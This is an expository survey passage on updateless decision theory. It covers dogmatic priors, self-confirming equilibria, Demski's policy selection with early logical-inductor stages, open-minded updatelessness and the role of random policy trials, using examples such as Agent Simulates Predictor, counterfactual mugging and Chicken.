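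*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives separate conditions for actions to have defined values and for predictions to be accurate. Its embedded Bayesian agents treat themselves as part of the world, so each hypothesis, called a universe, predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of uncertainty" if they give every possible finite history a positive probability, which ensures that every action has a defined value. They contain a "grain of truth" if, roughly, they give the true universe some weight. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, but only along the history it actually lives through.

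Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can be made slightly uncertain about its actions by adding one universe to those it considers possible, in which everything, including its actions, happens at random. But suppose this is the only universe that gives a certain action any chance. When the agent conditions on taking that action, it rules out every other universe, so it values the action by what would happen if everything were random. That value is well defined but has nothing to do with the action's real consequences. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, makes a similar mistake.

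If an agent becomes certain of its own policy, its probabilities conditional on following any other policy are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues then define them as limits, using a sequence of beliefs that retain some uncertainty but converge to the agent's actual beliefs. The result depends on which sequence one picks. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent is certain that both will cooperate. In the sequence that Meulemans and colleagues use, the shrinking remainder of the probability goes to both players defecting. In the limit, the agent expects that if it defected, the other would too, so defecting is worth 1 and it prefers to cooperate. One could equally assign the remainder to the agent defecting while the other player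 cooperates. That sequence converges to the same certainty that both cooperate, but it makes defecting worth 3, so the agent prefers to defect.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved that a prior can keep a Bayesian agent following an arbitrary policy by predicting disaster for any deviation. Their theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many possible actions and observations. Values are averages of future rewards, weighted by how much the agent cares about each period, so they also lie between 0 and 1. A prior is universal if it gives positive weight to every computable environment.

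According to the theorem, for any computable policy π, universal prior ξ and number ε > 0, there is another universal prior ξ′ under which the action prescribed by π is the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold. The history so far must be consistent with π, and the expected value under ξ of following π from then on must be greater than ε.

The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior is the mixture

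ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The weights of the two parts are in the ratio 1 to ε, so with ε at 0.01 the agent is about 99% confident that deviating from π would send it to hell. Both parts make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing it observes in that time can change this confidence. Deviating has value 0 if it leads to hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. The agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, so it keeps to π. It would deviate only if the value it expected from π fell to about 0.0099 or less.

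AIXI already chooses a whole policy that is optimal under its prior. The environments in the theorem respond only to the actions an agent takes, so a policy that is best from the prior is also best after each history that can arise. An updateless agent with the prior ξ′ would therefore also follow π. Being uncertain would not help the agent, and neither would giving some weight to the true environment, because every universal prior already gives some weight to every computable environment.

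The theorem shows that a prior can be universal and still cause this failure. Leike and Hutter designed this prior to do so, much as Garrabrant designed the rich trader, so a more natural prior might not have the same effect. A universal prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs on a chosen reference computer, so it depends on which computer is chosen. For an agent that only predicts computable sequences, changing the computer changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no comparable guarantee, because it may never explore enough to overcome a bias in its prior.

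### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists have found the same kind of belief in games. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players. These beliefs are correct about the situations that the players' strategies lead to. They can be wrong about other situations, and the players never see anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game.

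Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example with two countries and one foreign investor. Each country can either grant the investor a monopoly or require competition, and an international agency sets the policy for both. A unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under monopoly, of which the investor gets 2, and 4 under competition, of which the investor gets 1. Normally both countries grant monopolies and the investor puts one unit in each. One time in ten, one government refuses to grant one, and the investor moves everything to the other country.

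The agency's statisticians find that a country without a monopoly gets a benefit of zero. A country with a monopoly gets 3 nine times in ten and 6 one time in ten, for an average of 3.3. They conclude that monopolies are better. But if both countries required competition, the investor would still invest in each, and the benefit per country would be 4.

The agency has data on competition, but only from times when one country required it and the other did not. The same thing can happen with two policy-points. In the two-button problem, an agent that presses red both times would lose money by changing only one press to green, but would gain by changing both. Evidence about each single change would therefore count against the better policy.

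Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas warned about. In their example, a ruler takes one unit of a farmer's corn in peacetime and the whole crop of four units in wartime. War comes half the time, and the farmer plants because the crop is worth growing on average. An adviser notices that the heavy tax brings in four units and the light tax one, and recommends the heavy tax every year. The farmer stops planting, and revenue falls to zero. A wartime harvest is consistent with both tax policies, but it exists only because the farmer expected a light tax in peacetime. As in counterfactual mugging, the payoff in one situation depends on what the decision-maker would have done in another.

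The ruler discovers this mistake by acting on it. The agency in the other example never tries competition in both countries, so its mistake can last indefinitely. For the relocation argument, this means that an agent's errors about unchosen policies tend to persist only when it underrates them. It will adopt a policy it overrates and see the results, at least if it gets to choose repeatedly, but it may never find out that it has underrated one.

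Knowing how others make decisions can correct beliefs that experience does not. An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would rather earn 1 under competition than nothing. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would respond to a deviation. An agent that understood how a predictor worked could evaluate unchosen policies in a similar way, but it would need another source for that understanding.

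Experimenting also helps, but it doesn't correct every false belief. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what follows a single departure from the path of play. False beliefs about situations two or more departures away can persist no matter how patient the players are.

### Agents that predict their own actions

False beliefs about untaken actions do not always change the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues review results by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. In these games, if players respond optimally to beliefs that experience does not contradict, their play matches that of some Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would really do.

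This result no longer holds when agents also have to learn which rewards their actions bring. For that setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, can be this kind of subjective equilibrium. Each agent can hold beliefs that make its own policy look best and that its experience never contradicts. The proof covers both embedded agents, which treat their own actions as evidence about the world, and agents that do not.

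In one of their examples, the prior determines whether two agents cooperate. The agents are identical and repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described above, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this possibility a prior probability α and otherwise treats the other player's policy as an independent draw from the same range of policies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this range always defects against a defector. If α is greater than m/(1 + m), the agents eventually start cooperating and never stop. Otherwise they always defect.

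If m is 20%, for example, the threshold is one sixth. With α at 10%, the agents defect in every round. Their matching moves are evidence that they are copies, but an unrelated player that always defects would make the same moves. Each agent's confidence that it faces a copy therefore approaches only about 36%, and with these payoffs cooperating is worthwhile only if that confidence exceeds 50%. With α at 20%, it eventually passes 50% and the agents switch to cooperation. The agents are copies in both cases, but those that start at 10% never cooperate, which is the action that would settle whether they face a copy.

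Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs. A Bayesian agent already has some reason to explore, because information can improve its later choices, but this reason is often too weak to overcome a belief that deviating would be catastrophic.

Meulemans and colleagues model agents that condition on one action at a time, even when planning a whole policy. They set aside the version that conditions on the entire policy, as UDT 1.1 does, partly because they found it hard to formalise. Their theorem therefore closely parallels the relocation argument but does not prove it for updateless agents.

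It is hard to guarantee that an agent that predicts itself will have accurate beliefs, even along the path of play. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that uses a single prior to predict both its actions and its observations. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, this agent is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so none of them describes it correctly. Its beliefs therefore lack a grain of truth, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

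### Calibrated beliefs about one's own choice

An agent could avoid 0/0 by remaining uncertain about its policy, but this conflicts with a natural requirement for testing decision theories. Demski argues that we should judge a decision procedure by how well it does when put into a problem, and that this test is fair only if the problem gives the procedure accurate beliefs. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a genetic condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, so the two are correlated although smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. Agents who enjoy smoking and follow this advice would smoke whether or not they had the condition, so smoking and cancer would not be correlated among them.

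Demski calls a problem observation-calibrated for a procedure if, at each observation, the procedure receives beliefs that match the true probabilities given that observation. The true probabilities are those that result from running the procedure in the problem. If the procedure never takes a certain action at an observation, the true probability of that action there is zero, so calibrated beliefs must also give it zero. An agent that evaluates actions by conditional expectation then cannot assign that action a value.

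Demski considers three ways to deal with this:

- The agent could never choose an action that has probability zero. Whoever sets the problem could then force any choice by giving all the other actions probability zero, and a bad prior could rule out good actions for no reason. Demski regards this as a real defect.
- The agent could have a "trembling hand", which takes every action with at least some small probability. One then considers what happens as that probability approaches zero.
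- Calibration could apply to everything except the agent's beliefs about its own actions, as long as the probabilities conditional on each action are still correct.

Giving the agent a trembling hand, a small chance of choosing by mistake, supplies the missing values, but those values describe rare slips. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the results of rare and unpredictable trials were a poor guide to the results of a settled habit. Exempting beliefs about actions leaves open what makes a conditional probability correct if its condition never occurs. The rules of the problem may settle this, but an agent that does not know the rules cannot learn the answer by observing what happens.

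The same conflict arises for whole policies. If an agent always follows one policy, calibrated beliefs give that policy probability 1 and every other policy probability 0. The uncertainty that Demski and colleagues rely on to make Dai's formulas well defined therefore departs from calibration.

In any single observation-calibrated problem, updateless decision theory identifies the procedure with the best average result. To do so, it needs the probability that each possible course of events had before the agent observed anything. The problem does not give these probabilities, so the agent has to supply them as its own prior. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs, and Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of the updateless approach.

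## Choosing a policy with an early stage of a logical inductor

An updateless agent needs a prior, and a logical inductor does not have one. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposed using an early stage of the inductor as the prior. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and chooses a policy using the rough prices it has reached. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the better prices. Later conclusions can still affect the agent's action, but only in the way the policy specifies.

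### How the proposal works

The agent faces a numbered sequence of decision problems, and on problem n it cares only about its utility in that problem, U(n). It has time to compute Pₙ, the inductor's prices at stage n, before it acts, but it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, f(n). Demski suggests log n as one possible f. In base 2, an agent facing problem 2^1000 would choose its policy at stage 1,000 and apply it to the prices from stage 2^1000. These numbers are purely theoretical, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use.

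A policy here is a program that takes the whole market state Pₙ and outputs an action, so the later prices serve as the observation. One such program uses Pₙ to find the expected utility conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem did. So the agent can still choose to rely entirely on its latest beliefs, if that policy is best according to its early prices.

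Let Πₙ be the set of programs available on problem n, and let m = f(n). The agent picks

best(n) = argmax over p in Πₙ of Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p),

where Eₘ is an expectation at the prices of stage m, and argmax means the program for which that expectation is highest. The agent runs this program on Pₙ and does what it outputs. On occasional problems it instead runs a program drawn at random from Πₙ, which provides evidence about programs it does not prefer.

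This is close to Dai's second formula, with an early market state in place of the prior. The formula refers to an uncertain index x instead of n because n may be too long to write down. In binary, 2^1000 has 1,001 digits, whereas 1,000 has ten. At stage 1,000, traders may not yet be trading any sentence long enough to mention n, but they can trade short sentences that mention m. The early market therefore estimates each program's value for an unspecified problem x, given only that the agent chooses its policy for x at stage m. If f rounds down to a whole number, every problem from 2^1000 up to 2^1001 fits this description. Demski expects the uncertainty to do little harm, because the chosen program can later look up prices of sentences about the actual n and act accordingly. To make the early prices of short sentences reliable, Demski also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that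 even traders with exponential running time cannot exploit.

The set of programs has to grow, or it might never include the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose 1,000 programs are each worth 0.5, and the market's estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The agent picks the program with the highest estimate, which will be near 0.6, and gets 0.5. The estimate for each program may become accurate in time, but if new programs arrive fast enough, the market will always overestimate some of them, and the agent will keep choosing those.

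Traders can prevent this if the set is small enough for them to search. Suppose the chosen program does 0.1 worse than its estimate on average. A trader may be unable to predict which program the agent will choose, but it can find every program whose estimate is within, say, 0.05 of the highest and bet that each one is overrated. When the bet on the chosen program is settled, the trader profits and the overestimates shrink. Demski did not work out how slowly the set must grow for a trader to do this in the time available at stage f(n), but thought it quite likely that some rate works.

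These bets correct only overestimates. The relocation argument still applies to programs that the market underestimates, and the proposal relies on the random trials to correct those errors.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The proposal is most useful when an agent can work out what a predictor has already done. In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's calculation and find out whether the closed box contains the million. An agent that knows this before deciding will take both boxes. The predictor may be too weak to simulate the agent's full calculation, but it can still recognise that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty.

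In Demski's setup, the predictor uses the prices of stage g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n, and fills the closed box according to its price for "the agent will take only the closed box". If the agent settles into consistently taking only the closed box or consistently taking both, this price eventually becomes accurate. An agent that decides directly from Pₙ has, in effect, already seen the price, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

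An agent that chooses its policy at stage f(n) can do better if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). If n is about a million, g(n) is 1,000 and f(n) = log n, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20, when it can't yet work out what the predictor will do. The agent is still uncertain about what is in the closed box, and the contents depend on which program it chooses, because a predictor at stage 1,000 can work out that choice. Programs that take only the closed box therefore have higher expected utility. The agent chooses one of these and runs it at stage one million. By then it can tell what is in the box, but the program doesn't use that information to take both boxes.

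If f(n) were 10,000, the agent could work out the prediction before choosing a policy. The contents would look fixed, programs that take both boxes would look $1,000 better, and the result would be the same as with no early stage at all. The order of the three stages therefore decides the outcome:

| Order of stages | Prediction when the agent chooses its policy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| f(n) well below g(n), g(n) below n | Still uncertain, and dependent on the policy | Takes one box, $1,000,000 |
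| g(n) below f(n), f(n) below n | Already known | Takes both boxes, $1,000 |

The best program also depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever its price for the agent taking one box is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and still find the million every time. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to that price, each percentage point of probability on taking both boxes reduces the contents by $10,000 and gains only $10 on average, so the agent should always take one box.

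Demski's next example shows how early an agent may have to choose its policy. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers, but runs it only if they can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses a policy before it can tell whether it exists, planting is the best policy. But an agent that starts with sense data, or with axioms about itself, can immediately infer that it exists, so choosing at even a very small f(n) is too late.

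### Logical coins and blackmail

In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, such as a distant digit of π, a policy of paying is still worth $45 to an agent that considers both results equally likely. Demski's agent comes to choose this policy as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). When the agent later learns the digit, it will pay if the digit went against it.

If the digit is easy enough to compute by stage f(n), the agent will refuse to pay whenever it has lost. With a slower-growing f, the agent would also pay for easier digits, but it would take longer to reach sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that treats an easy sum as a coin toss has to take seriously some very strange possibilities about arithmetic.

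XOR blackmail tests for the opposite mistake, paying when paying achieves nothing. A predictor knows whether a rare disaster has occurred and whether the agent would pay if it received a certain letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true, and the letter explains this rule. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that there has been no disaster and refusing would prove that there has, so an agent that chooses by conditional expectation at that point will pay.

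Suppose the disaster costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of occurring, and the letter's sender demands $1,000. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, so it loses $990 on average. An agent with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when the disaster has occurred, and pays nothing. The disaster costs each of them $10,000 on average, because neither policy affects its probability. Demski's agent compares the policies before the letter arrives, so it eventually chooses to refuse.

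### The "functional form" of a decision problem

Using the early stage changes what the agent can learn by conditioning. Someone describing a decision problem from the outside can put different agents into it and see how each one does. In this sense the problem has what Demski calls a functional form, which takes an agent as input and gives a result as output. But the code of the agent inside the problem is fixed, and so is everything that follows from that code, so it is much less clear what it could mean for the agent to have chosen differently.

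Counterfactuals were meant to fill this gap. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that when an agent imagines making a different choice, it should imagine its decision algorithm giving a different output everywhere the algorithm runs, not only its own hardware moving differently. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent would then compare both cooperating, for a payoff of 2 each, with both defecting, for a payoff of 1 each. But nobody had a satisfactory formal account of how to construct these "logical counterfactuals".

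Demski is sceptical of attempts to find a suitable notion of counterfactual, and thinks the word allows so much freedom that a theorist can build into it whatever conclusion the agent was supposed to reach. Policy selection uses only ordinary conditional expectations, taken while the relevant facts are still uncertain. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent already knows the contents of the box at stage n, so conditioning on a different choice cannot change its beliefs about them. At stage f(n), the agent is uncertain about both the contents and its choice of program, and the two are correlated. Conditioning on different programs therefore gives different expectations about the box, much as putting different agents into the problem would.

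Each amount of prior computation has its own functional form, and Demski grants that none is uniquely correct. A problem can look quite different at stage 20 than at stage 10,000, as it did in the two-box example. What the agent could have done differently therefore depends on f, and Demski does not say how to choose f.

At an early stage, the value of an unchosen program is defined and can reflect how a predictor responds to the choice, but it may be inaccurate. The correlation between programs and boxes is only a pattern in early prices, which are accurate only if the market has had enough evidence about the programs, and that evidence again comes from trials. Demski argued that on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which the trials themselves have bad consequences, the proposal fails for any f that keeps growing.

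### How early to choose

Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick", because its success depends on choosing f well and there is no principle for doing so. The agent has to choose its policy after the inductor's beliefs have become reasonable but before the inductor works out the facts that the agent should ignore. The results concern only the agent's eventual behavior, which a slow-growing f delays for a very long time. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent first uses the stage 100 prices on problem number 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

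Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the proposal, asked whether the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging from the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to detect such problems, and also doubted that facts divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use. A policy can specify a different response to each thing the agent might learn, but the agent still has to judge these responses using its early beliefs.

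*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this is harder than choosing a policy for ordinary observations. In the usual models, the agent has unlimited computing power from the start and later receives only sense data, so it can write out a complete table of responses for its later selves to follow without thinking. But an agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable than the self that chose its policy. The earlier self can't contain a table covering every mathematical fact it might discover, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it does not understand.

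Richard Ngo suggested adding another level. An even earlier stage, f(f(n)), would decide how the agent should use the prices of stage f(n) to choose a program for stage n. On problem 2^1000, the agent would first consult stage 10, then stage 1,000, and finally stage 2^1000. Martín Soto replied that this gives the agent more protection against learning what it should ignore, but means that an even sillier selector makes the first decision. Soto and Demski had tried a version of the idea. In Soto's view, an early market is chaotic because it has updated too little, a late one knows too much because it has updated too much, and no general method can avoid both problems unless one already knows which information to update on. Soto concluded that researchers should study particular priors, such as the human one, instead of looking for a general solution.

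Demski agreed that human intuitions about what to ignore seem to be a better guide than a formula. An agent that updates on too little can end up serving the wishes of beings that do not exist, and one that updates on too much can miss chances to coordinate with others.

The agent needs to select which facts to use, but any rule of this form only selects a time, through f, and extra levels do not change that either. If the digit in a logical coin toss is easier to compute than the facts the agent needs to judge its policies, any stage late enough to reflect those facts also reflects the digit.

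*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a note based partly on a discussion with Demski, gives a partial answer about which facts an agent should learn before choosing a policy. Suppose a predictor will ask for $1 if a bit is 0, and will pay $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first with 75% probability. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. Paying only if the second bit is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, because the agent refuses when the first bit is probably 0. So the agent should look at the second bit before choosing a policy, provided that the predictor keeps that bit fixed when working out what the agent would have done. If the predictor changes that bit too, the agent should choose a policy before looking.

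More generally, *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that an agent should update on everything the predictor holds fixed and only then choose a policy. The proof uses ordinary probability and does not quite cover logical inductors. An agent can use this rule to decide what to ignore in a given problem only if it has already learned how the predictor constructs its hypothetical cases.

Even a well-chosen early stage leaves the agent with a policy it cannot revise. Demski thought the chosen program would probably have no reason to replace itself with another fast program, since it could look up the inductor's beliefs about what the other program would do and then do that. But Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, and thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

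### Letting the agent decide when to stop thinking

Dai (2011) had made a related proposal, UDT 2, several years earlier in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless agents, one of which has far more time to think. While working out the consequences of its options, the slower agent is likely to simulate the faster one, learn what it does, and defect. The slower agent would have done better to settle on a policy before learning this.

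UDT 2 changes the agent's options to programs it could turn itself into, and the agent takes into account how long it spends deciding. It periodically interrupts its thinking to estimate what would happen if it became each possible program now. One option is to keep thinking and reconsider later. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents might turn themselves into a program that cooperates only if the other has become the same program within a time limit. The slower agent then has a reason to commit in time even if it has already simulated the faster one, because otherwise the faster one defects.

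UDT 2 thus has no fixed f, but it isn't precisely defined, and Dai later expressed dissatisfaction with it. When Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, Demski said that policy selection could be defined precisely and that f determined how updateless it was, but did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong. The two are more similar than they seem, because an agent using policy selection can also choose a program that thinks for longer before settling on a strategy.

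An agent that decides for itself when to stop must be able to tell that its early beliefs are poor. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that logical induction does not guarantee this. If the early prices wrongly favour committing at once, the agent will commit at once. UDT 2 therefore chooses f using the same early beliefs whose unreliability made f hard to choose.

### Why universal inductors did not supply a prior

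Researchers had hoped to avoid choosing an arbitrary early stage by using a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that sees no proofs and whose prices form a probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of a mathematical theory gives probabilities that behave like those of a logical inductor for that theory. Learning mathematics then becomes ordinary conditioning, and the distribution before conditioning looks like the prior an updateless agent needs.

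This prior represents uncertainty about which theory or sequence the agent is dealing with, but a logical coin requires uncertainty about the result of a computation. A short program generates all the digits of π, so a universal inductor gives the whole sequence a positive probability. Given enough of the early digits, a sufficiently advanced inductor assigns a high probability to the correct value of a distant digit, even if its input doesn't identify the sequence as π, so that digit can't serve as a coin.

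*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out how such an agent would respond to a logical coin that pays $2 on one value and costs $1 on the other. If the agent is nearly certain that the coin has the favourable value, it expects a policy of paying on the unfavourable value to cost almost nothing, so it adopts that policy and collects $2. If it is nearly certain of the unfavourable value, it refuses to pay. This looks like the best possible result, because the agent collects the $2 whenever it is available and never pays the $1.

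Whether it actually collects depends on how the predictor simulates it with a false digit. Traders may compute π by different methods, including encrypted calculations, random sampling and programs that check themselves for errors. A predictor that alters only the obvious calculations leaves the others intact. Imagine two inductors that have the same beliefs about the true digit and differ only in how they arrived at them. The first inductor's richest traders compute π in a way the predictor overlooks, so its simulated version still believes the true digit and would pay, and the predictor rewards the real one. The second inductor's richest traders use a method the predictor alters, so its simulated version believes the false digit and would refuse, and the real one gets nothing.

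*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair to the agent. On this view, an agent facing a logical coin is trying to influence a computation that the predictor runs, and it need not care about worlds where mathematics is different. This weakens the case for making f very small, since failing to pay on some logical coins may not be a fault. The argument doesn't affect Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor tries to foresee the agent's real choice and there is no false digit.

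### When other agents also choose early

Other agents can make it risky to think for longer. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). In the version in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a driver gets −10 in a crash, −1 for swerving while the other dares, and 0 for daring while the other swerves. If one driver visibly commits to daring, a responsive opponent will swerve, so each driver has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do.

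*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two updateless agents as racing to make "the most uninformed decision". Each wants to settle its policy first, so that the other has to respond. The race leaves them less time to decide, even though choosing a whole policy is more complicated than choosing a single action, and choosing a good one requires understanding how the other agent will respond. Demski argues that agents normally learn from past play which of several possible equilibria they are in, and that they lose this advantage by choosing a policy before learning.

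A single agent can coordinate with its later selves because they all use the same prior, but separate agents may have quite different priors. Suppose two drivers each believe that the other has a 5% chance of daring no matter what, and will otherwise foresee their policy and give way. By each driver's own prior, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so both commit to daring and both get −10. A driver that waited to see the other's commitment and responded to it would have lost only 1.

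Updateless agents can choose a policy of responding to evidence, including someone else's commitment, but they have to judge from their priors which evidence their actions should depend on. Each of the two drivers could have adopted a policy of swerving if the other had already committed. Neither did, because each expected, based on their prior, that such a policy would encourage the other to commit.

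A commenter on Demski's post argued that thinking longer does not make an agent exploitable. On this view, an updateless agent will swerve for a driver who was always reckless, but it can refuse to swerve for a clever driver who became reckless to exploit it, and a clever driver who foresees this will not try. Another commenter replied that they would still refuse to swerve against such an agent, because they would expect it to simulate them, find that they would not give way, and conclude that swerving was its best option. The two did not settle the point. Greater capability could help agents cooperate to avoid collisions, but it also helps each agent gain at the other's expense, so we would need a reason to expect cooperation to win out.

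Demski suggested in 2019 that an agent might learn to be updateless. It would learn to solve the problems that updateless decision theory was designed for, rather than stick to a fixed prior. If agents learned from much the same world before choosing their policies, they would also be more likely to choose from the same standpoint.

### Letting the prior change

Open-minded updatelessness allows an agent to revise its prior without updating on everything it observes. Macé and colleagues focus on possibilities the agent has never thought of, rather than ones it considers unlikely. When the agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it works out what prior it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among the policies consistent with its past actions.

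In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. At first, she hasn't considered that a driver might be crazy and dare no matter what she does, so her best policy is always to dare. If she sees the other driver dare, she thinks of this possibility. Suppose she decides that she should have given it a prior probability of 20%. A policy of daring in response is then worth −2, since she crashes against crazy drivers, while a policy of swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. With these payoffs, she would swerve for any probability above 10%.

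A normal driver who foresees this can exploit Alice by daring, which makes her think of crazy drivers. Against that driver, Alice gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got without reconsidering. Macé and colleagues still prefer that she reconsider. They show that, in general, no policy can be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to this kind of exploitation, and they think avoiding exploitation should not take priority. They leave open how an agent should set its prior when it becomes aware of something new.

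Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that even an agent aware of every possibility may need to change its prior. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin once and then asks for $100 every week, explaining that it would have paid $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. An updateless agent that pays once will keep paying forever for the same toss. The prior can also favour refusing, as it did when a second predictor rewarded refusal. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The broad prior that an agent needs in order to learn will probably include something like the lizards.

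Demski's remedy, Eventual Learning, resembles f(n) but applies to observations as well as to mathematics. At each time, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time, which moves forward without limit. The agent can pay in a counterfactual mugging when the coin toss is recent, but it eventually updates on any given toss and stops paying for it. How far the earlier time lags behind the present has to be chosen, just as f does.

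The main objection is that an agent that will update later has a reason to commit now to following its current prior. Demski answers that this reason is only as good as the prior. We are still working out which prior we would endorse, and an agent in that position should not commit to its first guess. One response to the post proposed keeping the prior for physics while updating freely on logic. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses to pay on a logical coin once it has worked out the digit. Demski had considered a similar division in 2019 and was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

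*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers a more concrete method, which treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses. Suppose the builders of a machine want it to serve human values, and think it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies. The machine will soon find out which. Suppose also that, whichever hypothesis is true, people care as much about what the machine would have done had the other been true as about what it actually does. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

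| Policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski's method starts from what an updating agent would do (the last row) and departs from it only if the new policy does no worse under any hypothesis. Of the policies that meet this condition, it picks the one with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. In this example, any policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the machine makes what people want.

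A commenter objected that making rainbows is the right answer if people really care equally about both cases, because rainbows are cheaper. Demski replied that the equal odds represent the builders' ignorance of their true values, and that always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if those values favoured puppies. The method also has a technical weakness when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Neither can gain without the other losing, so both gains are zero under every permitted policy, which makes the product zero too. The method then gives no reason to prefer an improvement that would benefit all the other hypotheses. A sufficiently broad prior contains an opposite for every hypothesis, so no departure from updating is acceptable to all of them.

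## Random trials of policies and the Troll Bridge problem

Demski's policy-selection agent takes the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem only because it sometimes picks a policy at random. Without these trials, Garrabrant's rich trader could hold down the estimated value of every program that takes the ten, just as it held down the value of the single action. The trials eventually force the trader to pay out. Demski thought the case barely worth mentioning, but it shows that choosing a policy in advance doesn't correct the estimates by itself, so a great deal depends on what the agent can learn from trying a policy.

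### Trials that a predictor can foresee

In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, trials of single actions misled the agent because the market could not predict them. As Demski explains in *Predictable Exploration*, these trials show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, but it needs to know what happens when it acts reliably. If the agent can predict its own trials, however, nothing again constrains its estimates for other days.

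Policy selection avoids this conflict by using two stages of the inductor. The agent holds a trial when the early prices give one a low probability, for example when the stage f(n) price of "there is a trial on this problem" is below 1%. As with Garrabrant's exploring agent, the price then settles near the threshold, and the early market cannot predict which problems will have trials. But anyone who can compute the early prices can apply the rule to identify those problems. If f(n) = log₂ n and n is about a million, this takes only the prices of stage 20, which a predictor running to stage 1,000 can easily compute.

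Such a predictor responds to a program on trial exactly as it would if the agent had chosen that program on its merits. Suppose the large reward in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem depends on this predictor's price for the agent taking 5. Trying a program that takes 5 then earns 0.105, and trying one that takes 10 earns 0.010. The two programs would earn these same amounts if the agent ran them routinely, so the agent learns to take 5.

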